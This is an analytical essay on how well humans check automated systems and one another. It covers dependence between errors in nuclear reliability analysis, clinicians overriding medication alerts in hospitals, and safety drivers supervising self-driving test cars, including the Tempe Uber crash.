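The Davis-Besse operator pressed the wrong button for each of the two steam generators. The mistakes were probably not independent, because someone who picks the wrong button once is likely to pick the matching one next. Analysts call this *dependence*, meaning that failure at one task changes the chance of failure at another.

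*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) illustrates dependence between errors with a technician who calibrates three safety instruments. In the example, the technician has a 1% chance of setting up the test equipment badly, which makes all three instruments seem to need adjustment. Half of these setup mistakes are small, and the technician then adjusts the first instrument without suspicion but becomes suspicious at the second nine times in ten. The other half are large and much easier to notice. With the handbook's figures, the technician gets all three instruments wrong about one time in 2,000. If the technician instead had an independent 1% chance of getting each instrument wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million.

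Analysts rarely have enough information to reason through each case like this. The handbook, which was a draft in 1980 and appeared in its final form in 1983, therefore offers a shortcut as part of a method called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst judges how closely two tasks are related, for example in time, place and function, and chooses one of five levels of dependence. If *N* is the chance that the second task fails by itself, its chance of failing after the first has failed is:

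- zero dependence: *N*
- low dependence: (1 + 19*N*)/20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6*N*)/7
- high dependence: (1 + *N*)/2
- complete dependence: 1

At low dependence, for example, the first failure causes the second in one case out of 20. In the other 19, the second task fails at its ordinary rate.

Suppose a worker makes an error one time in a hundred and a colleague checks the work. The table compares a mediocre checker, who misses one error in ten when working independently, with an excellent one, who misses one in a thousand.

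| Dependence | Both fail, mediocre checker (*N* = 0.1) | Both fail, excellent checker (*N* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Low | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Moderate | 0.0023 | 0.0014 |
| High | 0.0055 | 0.0050 |
| Complete | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the checker and the worker are independent, the excellent checker lets through a hundredth as many errors as the mediocre one. At high dependence the difference nearly disappears, because the checker usually fails for the same reason as the worker. A manager would then gain more by giving the checker a separate instrument or a fresh view of the problem than by finding a more careful person.

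The percentages behind these formulas were close to guesses. Swain and Guttmann called them "interim values", chosen to give believable answers. They considered setting low dependence at 25%, but rejected it because even a slight connection between tasks would have raised the combined probability enormously. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook recommended revising the values when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

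### Floors on combined probabilities

An accident sequence may give a crew three or four chances to recover. Multiplying the small probabilities of failing at each one soon produces a figure too low to believe. In an example from Swain and Guttmann, three independent tasks with error rates between one in 1,000 and one in 200 would all fail less than twice in 100 million attempts.

Many analysts therefore set a minimum for the combined probability of all the human failures in a sequence. NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, as quoted by Presley and colleagues, suggested not going below about one in 100,000 without a justification. Something the analyst left out, such as a heart attack in the control room, could defeat every action at once, and that possibility is hard to rule out. Some later guidance lowered the minimum to one in a million. NRC guidance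 on SPAR-H, a simpler method that the agency's own analysts use, includes steps for accounting for dependence and applying a minimum value.

Presley and colleagues accept the reason for a floor but object to applying it everywhere. A crew with five chances to recover may get the same failure probability as a crew with two, which hides the difference between them. Analysts can also count one cause twice. Suppose the chance of a heart attack that would keep the crew from recovering is one in 100,000, and two accident sequences start from the same event. If the analyst applies the floor to each sequence and adds them, the heart attack contributes two in 100,000, although its chance is still one in 100,000.

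They suggest calculating the risk without a floor first, then adding one to see whether the decision would change. If it would, analysts should examine the sequences responsible in detail. This seems sensible, since Presley and colleagues say that neither one in 100,000 nor one in a million has a particular technical basis. But it relies on analysts being willing to doubt a favourable result.

### Predictions compared with real crews

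Researchers tested the predictions in two large studies. In the larger one, 14 licensed crews worked through simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how the crews would do (NRC, *The International HRA Empirical Study*, 2014). The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing the crews' results. A later American study used four crews and nine teams of analysts. Several of the analyst teams used the same method, so researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst (Liao, Forester and colleagues, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, 2014).

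*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) gives the results of both. "Bleed and feed" in the table is an emergency way to cool the core by opening relief valves and pumping in water.

| Study | Required action | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| International | Isolate a leaking steam generator, standard case | 1 of 14 |
| International | The same, with radiation indicators failed | 7 of 14 |
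| International | Shut off a leaking relief valve, correctly shown as open | 0 of 7 |
| International | The same, with the valve wrongly shown as closed | 7 of 7 |
| International | Start bleed and feed before the steam generators dry out | 0 of 10 |
| International | The same, with two of three level gauges stuck | 7 of 10 |
| American | Start bleed and feed despite a false reading of backup flow | 0 of 4 |
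| American | Protect pump seals while a failed power panel causes many alarms | 4 of 4 |
| American | Isolate a leaking steam generator after a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 |
| American | Isolate a leaking steam generator, standard case | 0 of 3 |

The relief-valve test recreated part of the problem at Three Mile Island. Crews had five minutes to close a second valve after the relief valve failed to shut fully. Every crew with a correct indicator closed it in time, and all seven crews with a false indicator failed to. If the indicator had made no difference, all seven failures would have fallen in the false-indicator group about once in 3,400 times.

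The stuck level gauges stayed just above the written criterion for starting bleed and feed, so it would never be met. Many crews were absorbed in trying to restore feedwater and didn't question the levels. But in the American study, all four crews realized that an instrument was wrong when it showed full backup flow while no water was reaching the steam generators.

These aren't failure rates for real plants. The researchers made some scenarios much harder than those in ordinary risk studies and often set stricter time limits. Some crews counted as failing did the right thing a little later.

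The analysts mostly recognised which actions would be hardest, but disagreed widely about the probabilities. In the international study, their estimates for the same action typically differed by a factor of 30 to 100 for the steam-generator leaks, even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest. For the loss of feedwater, they differed by a factor of about 10. In the American study, estimates usually differed by a factor of 10 to 30, but for the easiest action they differed by a factor of about 1,000.

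Analysts also tended to underestimate how likely crews were to fail at the hardest actions. According to the NRC, some had not considered how a crew would work out what was wrong. Others identified the right difficulties but barely raised their estimates of failure. No method consistently gave high estimates, so a regulator can't get a safe upper estimate just by choosing a particular method.

For easy actions, the studies can't show whether the predictions were accurate. When no crew failed, the highest plausible failure rate was still about a thousand times the lowest, and the data ruled out only rates above about one in ten. Showing that crews fail less than one time in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

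The studies did produce some evidence about dependence. All seven crews that started bleed and feed too late with the stuck gauges still started it within 25 minutes of the steam generators drying out. Most analysts had expected the first failure to make a second more likely, and so were too pessimistic. At high dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, so all seven would have succeeded less than one time in a hundred. At moderate dependence, they could have done so about one time in three. The result counts against high dependence in this case but is compatible with weaker dependence. By then the crews also had clearer signs that something was wrong, which a formula based only on how closely two tasks are related would not account for.

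### Newer methods and data

The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by utilities, responded to the disagreement between analysts with a new method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). In NRC guidance on one version, issued in 2020 for assessing events and plant conditions, the analyst considers how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action, for instance by leaving less time, then recalculates the probability that the next action fails. This could account for crews that recover because the signs have become clearer, but it still depends on the analyst's judgement of what has changed.

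Better data would help. Researchers now gather results from full-scale simulators in databases such as SACADA and HuREX. Idaho National Laboratory has also collected data more cheaply, from 36 students and 36 professional operators using simplified simulators.

Yang and Park used the student results to estimate dependence directly, because the professionals rarely made errors on such simple equipment. Their estimates for eight example pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with THERP's 5%, 14% and 50% for its three middle levels. Taken at face value, this suggests that the old formulas give too much credit to second checks.

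The evidence is still weak. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. All eight pairs had at least one such trial, and a pair with none would have had an estimated dependence of zero. Yang and Park also assumed that a student unaffected by an earlier mistake would fail one time in a thousand, although students failed the first action in these pairs 6% to 33% of the time. They estimated dependence at 25% for one pair, but that estimate falls to about 6% if the students' independent failure rate on the second action was really 20%. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are adding more data.

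### How much the result depends on the credit

In the example plant, feedwater and its automatic backup fail together once in 10,000 years. Suppose the crew then has two ways to restore cooling, with the same failure rates as the worker and the excellent checker. If the analyst treats the two actions as independent, the chance of core damage from this sequence is one in a billion per year. If the analyst instead assumes high dependence, it is about one in two million per year, or 500 times greater.

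How much the assumption changes a plant's total risk depends on what else could go wrong. If other accidents that no crew could stop have a combined chance of one in 100,000 per year, assuming high dependence instead of independence raises the total by only about 5%. The assumption matters most at a plant whose designers have removed most of the other risks and count on the crew for the rest.

Leaving out wrong overrides can matter even more. Suppose that in one out of every 10,000 losses of feedwater, the crew in the example also switches off a working backup and fails to restore it in time. This adds a risk of about one in 100,000 per year, ten times the original estimate of one in a million for a crew with a single recovery action. If the crew made this error in one out of every 1,000 losses, the added risk would cancel nearly all the benefit of having a crew, consistent with the break-even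 formula.

Three Mile Island is a single case, so it can't establish how often operators interfere with working equipment. The simulator studies don't supply that rate either, because they scored crews on whether they completed required actions in time, not on such interference.

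## Clinicians and automated medication systems

Unlike nuclear plants, hospitals make enough mistakes with drugs for researchers to count failures and catches directly. A dose passes through four steps. A doctor prescribes it, someone transcribes the order into the record nurses work from, the pharmacy checks it and dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient.

Machines now help with most of these steps. Doctors type orders into a computer, which eliminates bad handwriting and most copying. Decision-support software shows an alert if the dose looks too high, the patient is allergic to the drug, or two drugs may interact. Locked dispensing cabinets on the wards release drugs, usually after a pharmacist has approved the order. Nurses scan barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband to confirm that both match the order. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a state journal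 on medical errors, also lists "smart" infusion pumps, which store the usual concentrations and dose limits for each drug.

Automated medication systems mostly check clinicians' work, whereas missile officers and pilots check a machine. A doctor who overrides a false alert has still caught an automation error. When a doctor wrongly overrides a true alert, the patient is usually no worse off than in a hospital without alerts, because the mistake was already in the order.

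### Who caught errors in 1993

Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, studied 11 units at two Boston hospitals for six months, when doctors still wrote most orders by hand. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked staff about mistakes and read every patient's chart. The people involved in an error then spoke in confidence to an interviewer from their own profession. The researchers counted errors that had injured a patient or could have done so, which avoids the main problem with accident files.

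| Step where the error occurred | Errors | Caught before harm | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Transcribing | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Giving the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All steps | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Nurses caught 86% of the intercepted errors and pharmacists caught 12%. Nurses are the last to handle a drug, so they can catch mistakes made at any earlier step, but almost nobody is left to catch theirs. Staff stopped 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered, but only two of the 34 that arose when nurses gave the drug.

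These shares are only approximate catch rates. If a doctor ordered an overdose and both the pharmacist and the nurse let it through, the researchers counted three errors. A nurse who picked up the wrong vial and put it back may never have mentioned it, so the 2% figure is probably too low.

Catch rates also vary widely between hospitals. *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events*, a study of children in an Ethiopian hospital in 2014, found that staff caught only 20 of 235 prescribing errors, or 8.5%. They did better with dispensing errors, catching 15 of 21. The two studies defined errors differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap in catch rates for prescribing errors.

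Most medication errors do much less damage than a shootdown or an airliner crash. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), a companion paper on the Boston hospitals, estimated that there were 6.5 drug injuries per 100 admissions and that 28% of them were preventable. About 1% of the injuries were fatal, and none of those was preventable. Because medication errors are so common and several people have a chance to stop each one, researchers can measure catch rates far more precisely than they can for missile crews. But the rates mostly describe everyday mistakes, and staff may be better or worse at catching rare, disastrous ones.

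### What the machines prevented

One of the Boston hospitals then tested computerised ordering. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998) reports that serious errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%. Preventable injuries fell by only 17%, which could have been chance. A later study at a children's hospital, summarised by PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, also found fewer of these errors but no overall fall in injuries. Dosing errors, the most common kind in children, did not become less common, although the software had features meant to prevent them.

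Injuries are much rarer than errors, so these studies may have been too small to detect a real drop in injuries. Computers may also be best at preventing the errors that are least likely to hurt anyone.

*Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (Poon et al., 2010) provides the best measurement of how barcode scanning affects errors. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses at a Boston hospital that was introducing scanners unit by unit, and compared the doses with the orders. Excluding doses given early or late, nurses made errors with 11.5% of doses on units without scanners and 6.8% on units with them. Errors that could have caused an injury fell from 3.1% to 1.6% of doses. Transcription errors disappeared because the new system copied orders into the nurses' record electronically.

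Scanners therefore provided the check that the last step had lacked. There were about 15 fewer potentially harmful errors per 1,000 doses. This is a net figure, so scanning could also have introduced some errors.

### What the machines introduced

*Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), by the sociologist Ross Koppel and colleagues, examined the errors that an ordering system added at one teaching hospital. The researchers surveyed 261 junior doctors, interviewed staff and watched them use the system. They identified 22 ways in which it made errors more likely. For example, it spread a patient's drugs over several screens, so doctors could not see them all at once. Doctors also mistook displays of the pharmacy's stock for guidance on doses. Three-quarters of the junior doctors reported seeing each of these risks, which suggested that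 they arose at least weekly.

Critics told American Medical News (2005) that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital no longer used it. AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, noted that the results came from one hospital and one product. The study also did not measure how many errors reached patients or whether paper orders would have produced more. It is good evidence that ordering systems create new kinds of error, but it can't show whether this hospital was better or worse off with its system.

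Nurses sometimes supply information missing from computerised orders. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* describes four months of observation in two intensive care units. Nurses intervened 614 times on 534 prescriptions, 286 of which contained errors. Nearly 94% of the errors were missing information, such as how to give the drug or which fluid to dilute it in. Nurses did catch these errors, but they had to address many of them because they could not give the drug without the missing information.

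In an emergency, a nurse can override a dispensing cabinet and take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of research on these cabinets, reports that nurses also do this when nothing is urgent, partly to avoid delays such as queues. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysed 583 reported events from 2013 and 2014 in which staff had overridden a safety technology, and more than 75% involved cabinets. Like accident files, these reports don't show how often an override is dangerous.

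### Deaths after two installations

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, expected computerised ordering to reduce deaths among children transferred to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for specialist care. According to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005), the hospital installed the system in six days, and the death rate then rose from 2.8% to 6.57%. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 children admitted afterwards would have died, but 36 did. After adjusting for other differences between the children, Han and colleagues found that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the installation.

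An increase this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but other things changed along with the software. Staff could no longer enter orders until a child had arrived and been registered, so they could not get drugs ready while the ambulance was on its way. The hospital had also moved dispensing to a central pharmacy, and nurses and doctors spent more time apart. The comparison covered 13 months before the installation and only five months after it, so the time of year could also have affected the result.

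*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) examined a children's intensive care unit in Seattle that had installed the same type of system. The death rate fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system* (2007) found no increase in deaths at a third hospital among children admitted directly to intensive care.

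Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven specialists to reconcile the Pittsburgh and Seattle results. They called the two studies "almost non-comparable" because the hospitals had designed and introduced their systems differently. That seems right, and it means how a hospital installs a system can matter more than whether it has one. The Pittsburgh deaths also show a limit of counting the errors people catch. If a child died because a drug came late, the computer may never have displayed anything wrong for a nurse to reject.

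### Whether overrides are mistakes

Clinicians override most of the alerts they see. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review published in December 2025, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, states that override rates for drug alerts can reach 90% or more.

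A high override rate can be a sign of bad alerts or of careless clinicians. The December 2025 review describes a hospital where the software produced 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who ignored every alert would have been right about 44 times out of 48, but would have missed about four significant ones per admission. The hospital withdrew the system and later brought back a version with 75% fewer alerts.

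Researchers can separate good overrides from bad ones by reading the patients' charts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined drug interaction alerts in primary care, where the software had already filtered out many unimportant warnings. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 of the overrides and judged 68% appropriate.

If that share held for all the overrides, prescribers accepted 40 of every 100 alerts, rightly overrode 41 and wrongly overrode 19. Even if every accepted alert was correct, they overrode about a third of the correct ones (19 out of 59). The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so others may have done better. An "appropriate" override didn't always lead to good care. In 121 of these cases the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as the alert recommended, but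 the charts showed this monitoring in only 43.

Inappropriate overrides are also more dangerous than appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, reviewed 2,448 overrides and judged 82% appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The 18% of overrides that were inappropriate therefore accounted for more than half of these injuries.

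CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes one of those exceptions. A patient arrived at a rehabilitation hospital with an order for ten times the intended dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The computer warned the pharmacist that the dose exceeded the daily maximum. Hospital policy was to call the doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the alert without calling. The nurse gave the drug, and the patient died.

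Narrower alerts can work better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a 2025 study, covers an alert that appears only if a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had already taken such a painkiller and 4% otherwise. They seem to have used information that the alert didn't take into account, although earlier use doesn't prove that a drug is safe.

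Hospitals can also make alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of a specialist hospital, compares three levels of alert:

| Level of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The hospital assigned different alert levels to different problems, so the gap is partly due to the kind of prescription, but it is so wide that reminders were clearly almost useless. Mandatory alerts have the opposite weakness, because they leave a doctor little room to catch the computer's mistake. In the study, only drugs that a patient should not have at all triggered mandatory alerts, and for those drugs that restriction seems worthwhile.

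### The 39-fold overdose at UCSF

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy went into hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. He took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day because a rare condition made him prone to infections. That night, the hospital gave him about 39 tablets at once. Robert Wachter, who ran the hospital medicine division, interviewed the staff and made the case the centre of his book *The Digital Doctor*.

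In *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber describes a dosing error that began when a pharmacist asked a doctor to correct her order for a boy to 160 milligrams, or one tablet. The software defaulted to the unit she had used last, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. When she typed 160, the computer multiplied it by the boy's weight in kilograms, producing an order for 38½ tablets.

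In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter describes how a computer warned a doctor and then a pharmacist about an overdose, and both clicked past the warning. Doctors at UCSF received 30,000 alerts a month, and pharmacists received 160,000, or more than 5,000 a day. The pharmacist was working in a cramped room with three others and dealing with alerts about nearly every other drug.

A robot then packed the tablets. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says a technician pouring tablets from a jar would probably have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on.

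The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward and thought the dose looked strange. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she expected the barcode scanner to show whether the dose was right, but it only compares the drug with the order. When she scanned the first tablet, it showed that she needed 38 more. The boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had little reason to object. He had a seizure and spent about an extra week in intensive care, but recovered.

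The doctor and the pharmacist each overrode a correct alert, and the nurse accepted an error that the robot and the scanner had passed on unchanged. She treated the approvals and the scan as separate confirmations, but they all concerned the same mistaken order, much like the dependent checks in nuclear risk studies. Looking up the usual dose or asking the boy how many tablets he took at home would have been an independent check.

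Wachter may be too confident that a person handling the tablets would have stopped. PSNet describes a nurse who misread a correct order for 800 milligrams of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000. The nurse prepared the dose using 32 vials from three dispensing machines and two infusion bags, and the patient died within minutes. Handling every vial did not stop this nurse, though the quantity was as absurd as 39 tablets.

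In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter says that patients are far safer with computers than without them. The Boston figures partly support him, since staff missed 30% of the wrong doses that doctors ordered on paper.

### Wrong and missing alerts

The alerts at UCSF were correct, but David Lyell and colleagues tested what happens when alerts are wrong in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They had 120 senior medical students write prescriptions for nine fictional patients. The software gave correct alerts for some patients and no help with others. For the rest, it either failed to warn about a dangerous prescription or warned against a safe one.

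Correct alerts reduced missed prescribing errors by 38% to 47%, depending on how complex the case was and whether the researchers interrupted the student. But when the software failed to warn of a problem, missed errors rose by 25% to 33% compared with no software. The students also followed 52% to 66% of the false alerts. Complexity and interruptions had no clear effect on how much the students relied on the software. In a 2019 analysis, Lyell and colleagues found that students who made these mistakes had done less to verify the alerts.

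Students in a simulation may trust software more than experienced doctors do, and they had not spent years dismissing useless warnings. They readily followed false alerts, whereas clinicians on real wards often override alerts. Missing alerts may be the more serious problem in practice, because a doctor tired of false alerts can still assume that the computer would have flagged a real danger.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites a review in which qualified clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for a computer's wrong advice between 6% and 11% of the time. The article also describes a clear case of automation bias. A doctor prescribed Dilantin for a patient with seizures, but a pharmacy worker typed "dil" and chose the heart drug diltiazem by mistake. The nurse noticed that the dispensing cabinet's screen did not match the handwritten entry in the patient's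 record, but believed the screen.

### Screening orders with AI

Ordinary alerts apply fixed rules, which is one reason so many are useless. Newer software can use more of the patient's history. The software in the January 2026 allergy study, for instance, looks for records that a patient has tolerated a drug, which can identify false allergy alerts before they interrupt anyone.

Other systems learn what doctors normally prescribe for similar patients and flag orders that look out of place. Segal and colleagues (2019) tested one on an Israeli hospital ward. It raised alerts on only 0.4% of orders. Clinicians judged 85% of the alerts valid, and 43% led to a change in treatment. This is far better than most rule-based alerts do, though the study doesn't show how many errors the system missed. Software that learns from past orders may also accept a mistake that many doctors make, because it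 will look normal.

Such a system would almost certainly have flagged 38½ tablets of Septra, as the old one did. Its advantage would have been fewer useless alerts beforehand, which might have given the pharmacist more reason to read the Septra alert.

Language models can also read a patient's notes alongside the prescription. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety in 16 clinical specialties* (Ong et al., 2025) tested this on 91 planted errors in 40 fictional cases. For errors that could cause serious harm, pharmacists working with a model were about 1.5 times as accurate as those working alone. As in other experiments with planted errors, the pharmacists saw far more errors than they would in ordinary work.

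## Human supervisors of self-driving cars

When a safety driver takes over a self-driving test car, engineers can estimate what the takeover changed by running the software on the recorded sensor data as if the driver had done nothing. Someone reviewing a hospital chart, by contrast, has to judge whether a doctor was right to override an alert.

### Waymo's replays

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has published results from this method for the Phoenix area in Arizona. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that its cars drove with a safety driver in 2019 and 65,000 miles they drove without one from January 2019 through September 2020.

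After each takeover, the engineers simulated the next few seconds using the software version that had been running in the car. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user, a collision was possible but not certain, because the other person had been reacting to the safety driver's actions. For example, the software might have slowed for a pedestrian at the kerb, while the safety driver saw that the pedestrian was staying put and drove on. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so a simple replay would show their car hitting the slower Waymo. When there was an overlap like this, the engineers replaced the recorded behaviour with a model of how a person would brake or swerve after a realistic delay, then checked again for contact.

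The cars had 20 real contacts, 19 of them with a safety driver on board. In the replays, another 27 would have occurred if the safety driver had not taken over. Two of the real contacts would also have been somewhat worse, so Schwall and colleagues count them as simulated and report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. None of the 47 was severe enough to make a life-threatening injury likely.

By this count, safety drivers averted 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%. But in 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. The other four involved a pedestrian or cyclist bumping into the stationary car, a vehicle backing into it, another changing lanes into it, and another running a red light. A safety driver could have prevented few of these, so safety drivers probably averted much more than 59% of the preventable contacts.

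Not all 27 were simply software errors, since nearly every contact involved a mistake by someone else. In one replay, the software braked to a full stop for a driver coming the wrong way at night, and the other car hit the Waymo at 29 mph. The safety driver had responded better than could reasonably be expected. In four others, a car tried to pass on the right as the Waymo slowed for a right turn, and the software would have turned across its path.

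These drivers did much better than most people do in laboratory tests of monitoring, perhaps because they could intervene with so little risk of harm. In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the replay showed no contact. If that share applies to the same miles, there were at least 27,000 takeovers for the 27 contacts averted. An air-defence crew that overrode its equipment that often would do a lot of harm, but a safety driver who takes the wheel briefly usually does none. Waymo also chose people with good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness.

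### How far to trust the simulation

Waymo built the software, the model of other drivers and the simulator, and it has a stake in the results. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests that check, for example, whether a simulated car brakes like the real one, but those tests can't show how other drivers on the road would have reacted.

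In the model, every driver in the same situation reacts the same way, but real drivers vary. In some of the 27 simulated contacts, the other driver might have swerved in time. A distracted driver might also have hit a Waymo where the replay showed no contact. Because there were so many takeovers, these missed contacts could matter more. If one in a thousand of the "no contact" replays was wrong, the number of contacts that safety drivers averted would double.

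Schwall and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that 6.1 million miles are too few to conclude much about severe crashes. They also don't report how many contacts takeovers caused. The 27 therefore represent the benefit of having a safety driver before any harm is subtracted.

### Why disengagement counts are not catches

California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report *disengagements*, when the automated driving switches off. The state counts only certain safety-relevant cases, a narrower definition than Waymo's. Even so, the count alone doesn't show how many crashes safety drivers prevented, because a cautious driver will often take over when the car would have been fine. A company could also lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would probably make testing more dangerous.

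Drivers don't choose every disengagement. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, some owners of partly automated cars described switching the system off by accident while trying to show it that their hands were on the wheel. Others said the system had switched itself off because they weren't paying attention.

A takeover can also come too late. In March 2018 an Uber safety driver in Tempe, Arizona, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before her car hit a pedestrian. This disengaged the software, so in a simple count of takeovers it would be the same as one that saved a life.

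### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, it was travelling at about 44 mph towards a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what followed:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
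|---|---|
| 6 | Operator looks down towards the place where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Software detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it |
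| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision, then suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Operator turns the wheel |

The software had over five seconds of data on the pedestrian but discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

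The developers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

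This was an accepted error. The software would have hit the pedestrian even with nobody at the wheel, so the operator did not cause the death under the strict standard, but she clearly failed to prevent it under the looser one.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos from the cameras facing operators, but their checks over about ten months caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules.

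The operator had driven the route 73 times and received a performance reward. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Watching a show is more deliberate than the term usually suggests, but Uber could have foreseen it because it had already dismissed nine people over phone use. After the crash, the company restored the second operator and installed cameras that chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

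The NTSB also reviewed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars. In one, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Waymo's count of averted contacts does not include this kind of harm.

### Drivers who were watching

Better monitoring of operators would probably have prevented the Tempe crash, but watching the road is not always enough to prevent one. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a Swedish test track. Each driver followed another vehicle for half an hour, until it swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary dummy car or a filled rubbish bag. The automated car did not brake or warn the driver.

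Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road, and some also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Even after classroom training that explained which kinds of object the car would not avoid, 16 of 60 drivers crashed, compared with five of the 16 who read a two-page manual without that training.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drives and found that requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded. Every driver who crashed reported high trust in the car. But drivers rated their trust after the event, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing.

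The drivers were Volvo employees on a closed track, and a few of those who crashed said hitting the object in a controlled test probably wasn't dangerous, so the 28% may be too high for a public road. But these drivers had only 30 minutes to learn to trust the car, while the Tempe operator had months. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also found a weakness in human supervision. In a simulator, people supervising a car that steered itself began to respond to hazards later than when they drove.

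### Taking the supervisor out

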